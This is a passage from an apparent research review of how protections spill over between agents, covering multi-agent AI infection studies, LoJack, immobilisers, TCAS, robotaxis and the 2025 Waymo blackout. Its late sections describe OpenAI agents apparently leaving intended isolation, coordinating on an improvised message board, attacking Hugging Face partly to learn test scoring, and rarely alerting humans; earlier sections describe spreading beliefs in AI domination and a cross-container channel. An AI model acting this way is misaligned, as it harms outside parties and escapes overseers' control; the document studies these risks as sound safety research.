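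Even for GPT-4o mini, the warnings may not be the cause. An agent that remembers acting against an attack may be more likely to refuse the next one, whether or not it warns other agents. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give the active memory to one agent, send the malicious instruction to another, and score the remaining five on their existing five-point scale, which runs from actively resistant to actively compromised. They could then compare those scores with scores from runs where no agent had the memory.

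In a second experiment with 5,400 trials, Peigné and colleagues asked agents to carry out harmless but unusual requests. With some models, the defences that made the system safer also made agents less willing to help. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking an "autoimmunity rate", which measures how often a defence intervenes when nothing is wrong. In a partly protected group, unprotected agents would also be worse off whenever protected agents refused their legitimate requests.

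### How many agents read each message

The same protection can work well in one network and fail in another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models an infected agent that reaches k others and infects each with probability p. An outbreak can keep growing only if the basic reproduction number, kp, is above one. Making a model ten times harder to infect therefore leaves kp unchanged if each infected agent also reaches ten times as many others.

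On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one. By the paper's calculation, even the most resistant model it considers would pass the threshold on such a forum with more than ten agents. Ten is only a rough guide, because the infection probabilities come from tests of whether attacks succeed against a model, not from observed outbreaks.

Suppose p is 10%. If each agent writes to five others, an infection causes 0.5 new ones on average and dies out without any protection. On a forum with 101 agents, an infection causes ten new ones on average. Perfect protection that did not spread between agents would then have to cover 90% of them to stop the growth. Limiting who reads each post could also stop it, without changing the agents.

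The layout of a network can also make one agent especially worth protecting. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that shared a coding project. They instructed one agent to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales or support for AI domination over humans, and checked whether the others wrote it into their memory files as their own. The belief spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which was connected to the remaining four. They also found that adding a short warning about such beliefs to an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

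Together, these results suggest an experiment in which only one agent is warned. If that agent were the colleague in the middle, the four agents behind it might be nearly as safe as if they had all received the warning. Warning one of those four instead would probably do little for the other three.

Having many readers does not necessarily make an agent more likely to become infected. In 11 of the 12 simulated networks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents whose work was read by more of the other agents became infected earlier, but the schedule also gave them earlier and more frequent turns. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few eventually became infected. An operator might still protect the widely read agents first, because their output reaches more of the others.

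### When every agent runs the same model

In the main Cowpox experiments, all 128 agents used the same model. This saved computing power, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues say it also made the system more vulnerable, because an image that fools one agent is likely to fool them all. A cure that works on one agent is also likely to work on the others. When the researchers mixed two models and two systems for choosing images, the harmful image spread less well and Cowpox worked almost as well as before.

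Models can differ greatly in what they pass on. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the belief in AI domination spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A network that mixed these models would contain agents that blocked the belief without any added protection. An experimenter who counted only the agents with a warning would underestimate the network's resistance.

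Networks with a single model are useful for testing whether a mechanism can work at all. Cowpox shows that a few protected agents can help a large unprotected majority when their fix spreads, but this may not hold among agents with different designs and owners. The cure also spreads the same way as the attack. If a developer changed how agents choose images so that neither the harmful image nor the cure could be unfairly favored, both would stop spreading.

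Random pairing helps the cure spread too, because any agent may meet any other. In a company where agents talk mostly within their own departments, a cure made in one department might take much longer to reach the next. The infection would also spread more slowly between departments, so the effect on total harm is hard to predict without a simulation.

### Keeping the groups apart

Language-model agents are well suited to the two-stage experiment that vaccine researchers can rarely run, because a researcher can create many copies of the same group. The researcher can then record both infections and harmful actions among the unprotected agents, since an agent may do damage before it recovers.

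The design requires that agents in one copy cannot influence those in another, but Wu, Ying and colleagues found that this is not guaranteed. They examined 14 ways of running public tests of software agents and looked for unintended connections between supposedly separate runs. Using the default settings of one tool, mini-SWE-agent, they started a small service in one run's container, an isolated environment for software, and read its contents from another run's container. They supplied the service's address themselves, so the test does not show that an agent would have found the channel. Turning off the receiving container's network access closed the channel without stopping the container from running its own programs.

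## Studies of protective devices in everyday use

Researchers cannot observe the same city in the same year both with and without a protective device, as they can with copies of a group of software agents. They have to compare places, years or car models, which usually differ in other ways too. Car theft offers the best evidence on spillovers, because police and insurers record thefts of both protected and unprotected cars.

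### A tracker that thieves cannot see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the police recover 95% of stolen cars with LoJack and about 60% of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft is about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

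LoJack's maker doesn't allow any visible sign of the device on a car, so installing it doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen than others. If LoJack reduces thefts, it does so for all car owners alike.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used this property to measure the spillover. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, it covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. LoJack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. After LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that car thieves did not simply switch to burglary or robbery.

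Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. At $4,000 per theft, each device would save other people about $1,333 a year. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) cites a matching figure of over $1,300 from the study. In high-crime areas, one more device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost.

The buyer of a LoJack gets little of its total benefit. An uninsured owner with a 3% annual chance of theft would save about $90 a year on average, because LoJack cuts the loss from a theft by $3,000. That is about 6% of the total benefit, in line with Ayres and Levitt's finding that installers receive less than 10%. If the owner has theft insurance, most of the saving goes to the insurer.

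### Why 2% coverage could be enough

The slides put coverage at only about 2% of cars five years after LoJack enters a market. A device this rare can still deter professional thieves, because they steal many cars and each theft is another chance to take one with a tracker. If thieves choose cars at random, the chance of taking at least one is:

| Coverage | Thief steals 1 car | Thief steals 50 cars | Thief steals 100 cars |
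|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% | 87% |
| 3% | 3% | 78% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When 2% of cars have a LoJack tracking device, a teenager who takes one car for a joyride runs little risk of being caught through it, but a thief who supplies a "chop shop", where people dismantle stolen cars for parts, will probably lead the police there within a year. NBER reports that LoJack helped to break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles.

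LoJack is a poor guide to the benefits of gatekeepers. One LoJack tracker can lead to the arrest of a thief who would have stolen dozens of other cars, but a gatekeeper that avoids a reckless driver leaves that driver on the road to endanger other cars.

The study's main difficulty is that theft also affects how many people buy LoJack. *Property Is Theft*, a magazine column about the research, points out that when theft is common, owners buy more security equipment and regulators behave differently. The cities with LoJack had about 18 car thefts per thousand people a year, compared with 12 across the whole sample, so a simple comparison of cities would make the device look harmful. Comparing theft rates over time can instead exaggerate its benefit. If regulators approved LoJack when theft was at its peak, some of the later fall might have happened anyway. Crime was also changing rapidly in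 those years, so the 50% fall in Boston's theft rate after LoJack arrived does not measure LoJack's effect.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. If every three devices prevented one theft, 2% coverage would mean about 7 fewer thefts per thousand cars. That would be a 37% fall from 18 thefts per thousand residents if these cities had one car per resident, and a smaller fall if they had fewer cars. Yet a later paper on Mexico attributes to Ayres and Levitt an estimate of a 60% fall at this coverage. The two figures may describe different stages of adoption, since the first few devices in a city probably prevent the most thefts per device.

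### When thieves know which models have trackers

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studies LoJack in Mexico. Under an exclusive agreement with LoJack's distributor there, Ford installed the device free of charge in every new car of certain models. The programme began with the Ford Windstar in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and later covered nine models and four states, including Mexico City. Each transmitter was hidden, but dealers advertised the programme heavily, so thieves could learn which models to avoid.

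Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, matched with sales by state and model. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends within each state. He did not use unprotected cars as a comparison group because thieves might have turned to them. The ranges in the table are calculated from his standard errors.

| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change in thefts a year | Approximate 95% range |
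|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Ford models in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| The same Ford models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%. The increase was 156% in states within 320 kilometres and was not statistically significant farther away. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that the thieves were supplying parts for particular models, so they looked elsewhere for the same model, such as a Windstar, rather than stealing a different one nearby.

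This is the displacement that the burglar model predicts, and it makes the direct effect look larger than it is when protected states are compared with the others. If a car model had the same theft rate everywhere before the programme, its rate afterwards would have been 66% lower in the protected states than in the others (1 − 0.52/1.52). Thieves leaving protected cars alone accounted for only a 48% fall, and the rest of the gap came from thefts that had moved elsewhere.

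Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states, but that figure counts only the Ford models. Other models were stolen so much more often that a small percentage change in their thefts would matter more. The data are compatible with a large fall in thefts of other models in the four states, but also with 165 extra thefts a year, which would outweigh the 119 prevented. The study therefore gives good evidence that some thefts moved, but doesn't settle whether total theft fell.

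The very narrow range for protected cars probably understates the uncertainty, because only four states had the programme. In some of the paper's other calculations, the standard error is five to ten times as large, but the estimated fall in thefts stays between about 40% and 48% in all of them. Gonzalez-Navarro also used the most distant states as a comparison group, and found a slightly smaller fall in thefts of protected cars and the same increase in thefts of unprotected Fords.

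Within the protected models, the spillover was positive. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell whose service had lapsed. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so the owners who stopped paying seem to have kept most of the protection. They were free riding on those who renewed, though thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

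Neither approach solved the incentive problem. In the United States, hidden trackers helped everyone, but too few people bought them. In Mexico, advertising put trackers in more cars but shifted some thefts to other owners' cars. Ford ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs, and the models with LoJack had not gained market share.

Displacement on this scale may not be typical. Cook and MacDonald cite a review of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in particular places. Crime moved elsewhere about as often as it also fell nearby, and when it moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the direct benefit.

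### A device in every new car

A mandate removes the buyer's choice, but protection still spreads slowly because old cars stay on the road. The European Union required all new cars from October 1998 to have an electronic engine immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

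*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates for Dutch cars built before and after immobilisers became standard on each of 24 models, allowing for the car's age, the model and the year of the theft. Cars with immobilisers had a 72% lower theft rate. Once protected cars were on sale, the theft rate of older, unprotected cars was about 26% higher, although this estimate is imprecise.

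The working paper subtracts the 26% rise in thefts of unprotected cars from the 72% fall in thefts of cars with immobilisers to get a net fall of 46%. The overall effect across all cars differs from this figure because it depends on the share of cars with immobilisers. Suppose two groups of cars each suffer 100 thefts a year, and one group gets immobilisers. With the same percentage changes, the protected group suffers 28 thefts and the other 126, so the total falls from 200 to 154, or by 23%. The net reduction of 46 thefts is 46% of what the protected group alone would have suffered without immobilisers.

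If a fifth of cars were protected, the same percentages would imply 6% more thefts in total, because the increase among unprotected cars would exceed the thefts prevented. That would be impossible if thieves were only replacing cars they could no longer steal, so either displacement was smaller when few cars had immobilisers, or part of the 26% increase had another cause. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers the estimated net reduction in thefts to 40% and calculates that preventing one theft costs €1,700, the price of fitting 34 cars at €50 each.

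An immobiliser is invisible from outside, but Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was built, and a redesigned model is easy to recognise. The last cars built without the device looked most like protected ones and had a lower theft rate than earlier unprotected cars, as one would expect if thieves couldn't tell them from protected cars. But van Ours and Vollaard had no theft rate for these cars from before the change, so they could not establish that the resemblance protected them.

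### Aircraft that avoid one another

Collision avoidance equipment on one aircraft directly helps protect the other aircraft too, and unlike with theft, there is no thief who can choose another target. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which automatically reply with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before each reply. It repeats this about once a second, so it can estimate whether another aircraft is on course to come too close.

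The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The other aircraft needs only a transponder that reports altitude, and its crew may be unaware of the danger as the equipped aircraft passes above or below. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder.

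When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems also coordinate. The first to choose a direction, such as climbing, sends a message that stops the other from choosing the same one. If both choose the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which must reverse.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets limits on the share of collisions that may remain when an aircraft has such a system, compared with the number expected if neither aircraft had one. These limits are known as *risk ratios*:

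| The other aircraft | Highest permitted share of collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 18% |
| Has one but does not follow its advisory | 32% |
| Has one and follows its advisory | 4% |

The limits apply to the system's logic in simulated encounters where pilots respond in a standard way. They are not accident statistics; mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to calculate a separate rate for each pairing.

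According to the first row, TCAS is largely one-sided protection. A device on one aircraft prevents at least 82% of collisions, and the people in the unequipped aircraft benefit as much as those who paid for it. A second device, on the other aircraft, prevents most of the rest. If the two worked separately and failed independently, 3.2% of collisions would remain (0.18 × 0.18), close to the permitted 4%.

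These ratios imply that unequipped aircraft benefit substantially even when few others have TCAS. If a fifth of aircraft have TCAS, all have transponders, and any two are equally likely to meet, an unequipped aircraft's risk of collision falls by about 16%, because one in five of its encounters is with an equipped aircraft. The average risk across all aircraft falls by about 30%.

The middle row is less intuitive, because an aircraft whose crew ignores TCAS can be more dangerous to an equipped neighbour than an aircraft with no TCAS at all. The likely reason is that coordination restricts the neighbour's options. Its own system rules out the direction the other aircraft is expected to take, and the other aircraft then does something else.

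### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS). The Swiss air traffic controller responsible for them was also handling another aircraft at a second workstation, and he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend.

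Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing had not had TCAS and had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,000 feet below it. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS advisory correctly, but the aircraft still collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the other source.

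German investigators found that the rules on whether pilots should obey TCAS or a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO later made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. The accident shows that a monitor designed to work with others needs a rule about whose instructions take priority, although a single accident cannot establish how often coordination fails.

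### Automatic braking and the car in front

Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing ordinary cars have to a gatekeeper. It detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. In a 2017 study by Cicchino, cars with automatic braking and a collision warning had about 50% fewer rear-end crashes and 56% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries (cited in Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*).

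Each rear-end crash that automatic braking prevents also spares the driver in front, who may have no such system. If the system halves the chance that an equipped car runs into another, and a fifth of cars have it, an unequipped car's risk of being hit from behind falls by about 10%, while its risk of running into someone else stays the same. This assumes that nobody drives differently because of the device.

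Insurance claims help to separate the benefits to a car's owner from the benefits to other people. In the United States, *collision cover* pays for damage to the policyholder's own car, while *liability cover* pays other people for damage or injuries the policyholder causes. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, has reported that cars with both features have 14% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles and 24% fewer for injuries to people in them. These liability claims come closer to measuring the benefit to others than the total number of crashes does.

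Claims for damage to the equipped car are harder to interpret. They cover collisions that automatic braking may prevent, such as hitting the car in front, and others it usually can't, such as sliding off an icy road. They can also include cases where someone else hit the equipped car, if its owner claims from their own insurer first. A small fall in these claims could therefore mean the device has little effect in most crashes, or that a large fall in one kind of crash is partly offset by a rise in another.

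Automatic braking may cause more cars to be struck from behind, because a car that brakes harder or earlier than its driver would have gives the driver behind less time to react. One common research method cannot detect such an increase. Researchers who don't know how far each car has travelled sometimes use the number of times it was struck from behind as a substitute, which assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect that number.

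Suppose that unequipped cars run into others 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and equipped cars do so 62 times for every 100. The method gives a 38% benefit. If automatic braking had caused equipped cars to be struck 10% more often, the true fall in how often they run into others would be 32%, and the result would not include the extra crashes from behind.

Equipped cars also tend to be newer and more expensive, and their owners may drive differently. Comparing the same model with and without the feature removes some of these differences, but a buyer who pays extra for a safety option may still be a more careful driver. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, much of the evidence on partly automated cars comes from single features like this one, so it doesn't show how safe a whole system is when the driver hands over both steering and speed.

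### Robotaxis and the people around them

A robotaxi replaces the driver altogether. The American robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel, up to July 2024, with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected.

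These claims come from third parties, so they are more direct evidence of the effect on other road users than a count of injured passengers would be. But the injury result depends on only two claims, and claims can take years to settle. Waymo also took part in the analysis of its own cars. It chooses where and when they drive, so a fair comparison needs human drivers matched on roads, hours and weather as well as postcode.

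Waymo's researchers later analyzed crash reports from 56.7 million miles of driving, up to January 2025. Compared with their estimate for human drivers, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82% less common. If the benchmark is fair, pedestrians and cyclists benefit from robotaxi sensors that somebody else paid for.

Liability claims can leave out crashes that a robotaxi helps cause without being legally at fault. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and a human driver hits it from behind, that driver's insurer will usually pay. The crash then doesn't appear in the robotaxi company's claims record, even if a human driver in the robotaxi's place would have kept moving and avoided it. A fuller comparison would count every crash involving a robotaxi, whoever was at fault, and report separately how often other vehicles struck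 it from behind. It would still miss crashes between two other cars, for example when one swerves around a stopped robotaxi.

These braking and robotaxi comparisons count only crashes or claims that involve the equipped car. A lower count shows that other people are safer when they meet such a car than when they meet an ordinary one. The comparisons don't measure crashes among the surrounding human drivers, so they don't show whether those drivers crash with one another less often because traffic is calmer, or more often because they misjudge what an automated car will do.

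To find out whether robotaxis make human drivers safer, a researcher would have to count all crashes in an area, as Ayres and Levitt counted all thefts. At low coverage, the effect would be much harder to detect in crashes than in thefts. If robotaxis drove 1% of the miles in a city and never crashed with anyone, a human driver's risk of a two-car crash would fall by about 1%. Detecting that change between two equally long periods would require roughly 160,000 crashes in each, even if nothing else about the traffic had changed.

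## Incident reports: many agents reacting at once

Robotaxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but an average over millions of miles shows little about how they perform when hundreds of them meet the same problem on the same evening. This happened to Waymo's fleet in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Some cars stopped as a precaution and got in the way of other traffic, including emergency crews.

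### Dark signals in San Francisco

The power cut began with a fire at an electricity substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns to cross. In unclear cases, a car could send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and it then waited until someone replied.

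Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company declined to give the number of stalled cars at a hearing in January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released figures three weeks later in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

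Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and waits grew longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

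The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total also doesn't measure how long the cars stood still, but at two minutes or more each, the stops add up to more than 53 hours.

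SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported in its account of a city hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire. SFCTA also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

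The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. The city's emergency management director told the hearing that staff had called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars, so the backlog also delayed the people trying to get those cars moved.

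Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals, but accepts that its cars contributed. Neither the company nor the city has separated the delay caused by stopped robotaxis from the delay that the dark signals would have caused anyway. The blocked emergency crews are clearer evidence of a negative safety externality, because particular cars stood in their way.

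### How the backlog grows

The effect of a confirmation check depends on how many cars need one at the same time. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes of driving, so they send 100 requests a minute. If staff can answer 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute at first.

The growth then slows, because a waiting car sends no new requests. About 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes. Once 400 are waiting, the other 600 send 60 requests a minute, which is as many as staff can answer. From then on, 400 cars are waiting at any time, for an average of 6.7 minutes each (400 / 60). The table gives the same calculation for other fleets with the same staff.

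| Cars in the fleet | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the backlog settles | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | almost none | almost none |
| 700 | 70 | 100 | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 6.7 minutes |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,400 | 23.3 minutes |

A company with 500 cars would see no sign of the problem, but beyond 600, each extra car would leave one more car waiting. Waymo's history is consistent with such a limit. The company introduced the checks early in its deployment and says in its blog post that they worked during smaller power cuts. The actual limit is unknown because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

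A real backlog could be worse than the example, because stopped cars can block others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. Independent monitors caused deadlocks in the CoSafe tests for a similar reason.

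Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by autonomous vehicles in San Francisco in the months before August 2023, when Waymo won approval for commercial service. In December 2025, more cars needed help at the same time than before. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

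### The same software in every car

After the power cut, Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. It also now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example with 1,000 cars, if each car sent 40% fewer requests, the backlog would be eliminated without extra staff.

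A software update can fix every car in a fleet at once, but it can also spread a fault just as quickly. Waymo wants its cars to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". If the new software sometimes misjudged whether a junction was clear, every car in the blackout area would have the same fault, and fewer of them would request human confirmation before crossing.

The average number of failures doesn't show how likely many agents are to fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given evening. If the cars fail independently, about ten get stuck each evening, and hardly ever more than 25. If a single shared fault causes all the failures, all 1,000 cars get stuck on one evening in 100, and none do on the other 99. The average is ten per evening in both cases. A company with 25 recovery crews could cope with independent failures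 but not with the shared fault.

### A message board that spread an attack

Waymo's cars behaved alike because they ran the same software in the same conditions. They had little influence on each other apart from blocking one another's way. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's software agents also passed plans and methods to one another.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company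 that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The message board gave agents methods, stolen credentials and tasks they would otherwise have had to find themselves. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Participation then rose to over 90%. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

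Some of the agents would probably have behaved alike even without any messages. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal model, and many had been given a task that was impossible to complete as intended. Wijk and colleagues traced a harmless habit that spread partly by copying. One agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and a third then copied it.

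The sudden rise in participation after the discovery is good evidence that the board spread the attack. It doesn't show how many agents would have attacked without the board, because the investigation covered only agents that had used it. Those agents may also have been unusual, since most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

Deleting the agents' messages did not stop agents from sending new ones. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store after heavy use by agents had caused an outage, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. OpenAI started new tests the next day, and by 8 July agents were using the new store to communicate.

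### Refusals, vetoes and warnings

At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided not to take part. Wijk and colleagues don't report that it told the others, or that its refusal changed what any of them did.

An agent that silently refused to take part would have been very unlikely to prevent the attack. Once agents share their discoveries, one success is enough for all of them, so the harm follows the best-shot rule. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If half of them refuse to try, it is still 97%.

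An objection on the board could also stop a plan and protect someone outside the multi-agent system. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using email credentials on a system that agents had already hacked. It asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped it.

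The agents had developed vetoes to manage their shared tools, so an agent that objected had a recognised way to stop the others. But this didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. The agent that vetoed the email had probably also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Warnings about dangers to the agents' own work had a wider effect. After one agent apparently ended its run with a risky experiment, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and the group became much more careful about such experiments. The same channel could therefore spread caution as well as attacks. Ethical concerns about outsiders rarely changed what the agents did.

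No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one. An alert from any of the 1,200 agents might have brought OpenAI's staff in earlier. If each agent had even a 1% chance of sending one, independently of the others, an alert would have been almost certain. But agents that run the same model are likely to be similarly reluctant, so many of them may offer little more protection than a few.

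### What one incident can establish

The two incidents show that, outside simulations, remote checks can overload the people who carry them out and a shared channel can draw hundreds of agents into an attack. Neither incident shows how often this happens. Waymo doesn't say how many smaller power cuts its cars handled without trouble, so its failure rate can't be calculated.

The 1,200 agents influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. The fact that 700 of them joined an attack therefore does not establish a 58% chance that the next agent would join one.

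Investigators also tend to study cases where something went wrong. If an agent in another test had persuaded its neighbours not to attack, there might have been no incident to investigate. So we can't conclude that refusals seldom work just because they didn't stop this attack.

The findings about the agents' reasoning are less certain than those about the scale of the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

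There is some evidence that agents have made similar message boards in other cases. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise them since at least May 2026, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same. The investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to check whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work.

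### When agents belong to different organisations

OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident, so it had the authority to inspect or stop any of them. Nobody has that authority when the agents belong to several organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out which controls remain possible in that case. The researchers work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and prepared the framework for the Australian government. It offers guidance to organisations that use agents but no policy recommendations.

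The framework distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. According to a summary of the same title by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), organisations sharing an environment would first agree on the conditions for taking part, such as testing requirements and a way to resolve disputes. They would also need common systems for sending messages, identifying agents and monitoring the whole group.

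The rules could require each organisation to share its monitoring data. Someone could then look for patterns that no single agent reveals, such as prices rising together, and trigger a circuit breaker. Waymo's new alert does something similar within one fleet, by detecting problems that show up only in the total number of requests for help. If two robotaxi companies were caught in the same blackout, each would see only its own requests unless they shared their data.

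The framework lists risks and controls but doesn't measure how well each control works. The circuit breaker in the SWARM simulation helped only slightly, and an overly strict setting backfired.

Other controls limit how errors spread. Agents can exchange messages in a fixed format instead of free text, and organisations can use a mixture of models so that the agents don't all miss the same problems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives an example in which nobody attacked the system. One agent in a group with shared files made up a contact list. Another created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took this as proof that the list had been lost and tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

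On the open internet, an organisation can restrict what its agent can do, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option resembles an airline association whose members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. This option depends on reliable ways to identify agents and check their reputations, which are not yet widely available. Without them, one malicious agent could pose as many and vouch for itself.

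The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI governed all the agents, so they belong with the systems that are easiest to control, but they harmed a company that had no say over any of them. Rules agreed among agents' owners would protect such a company only if they also covered harm to outsiders.
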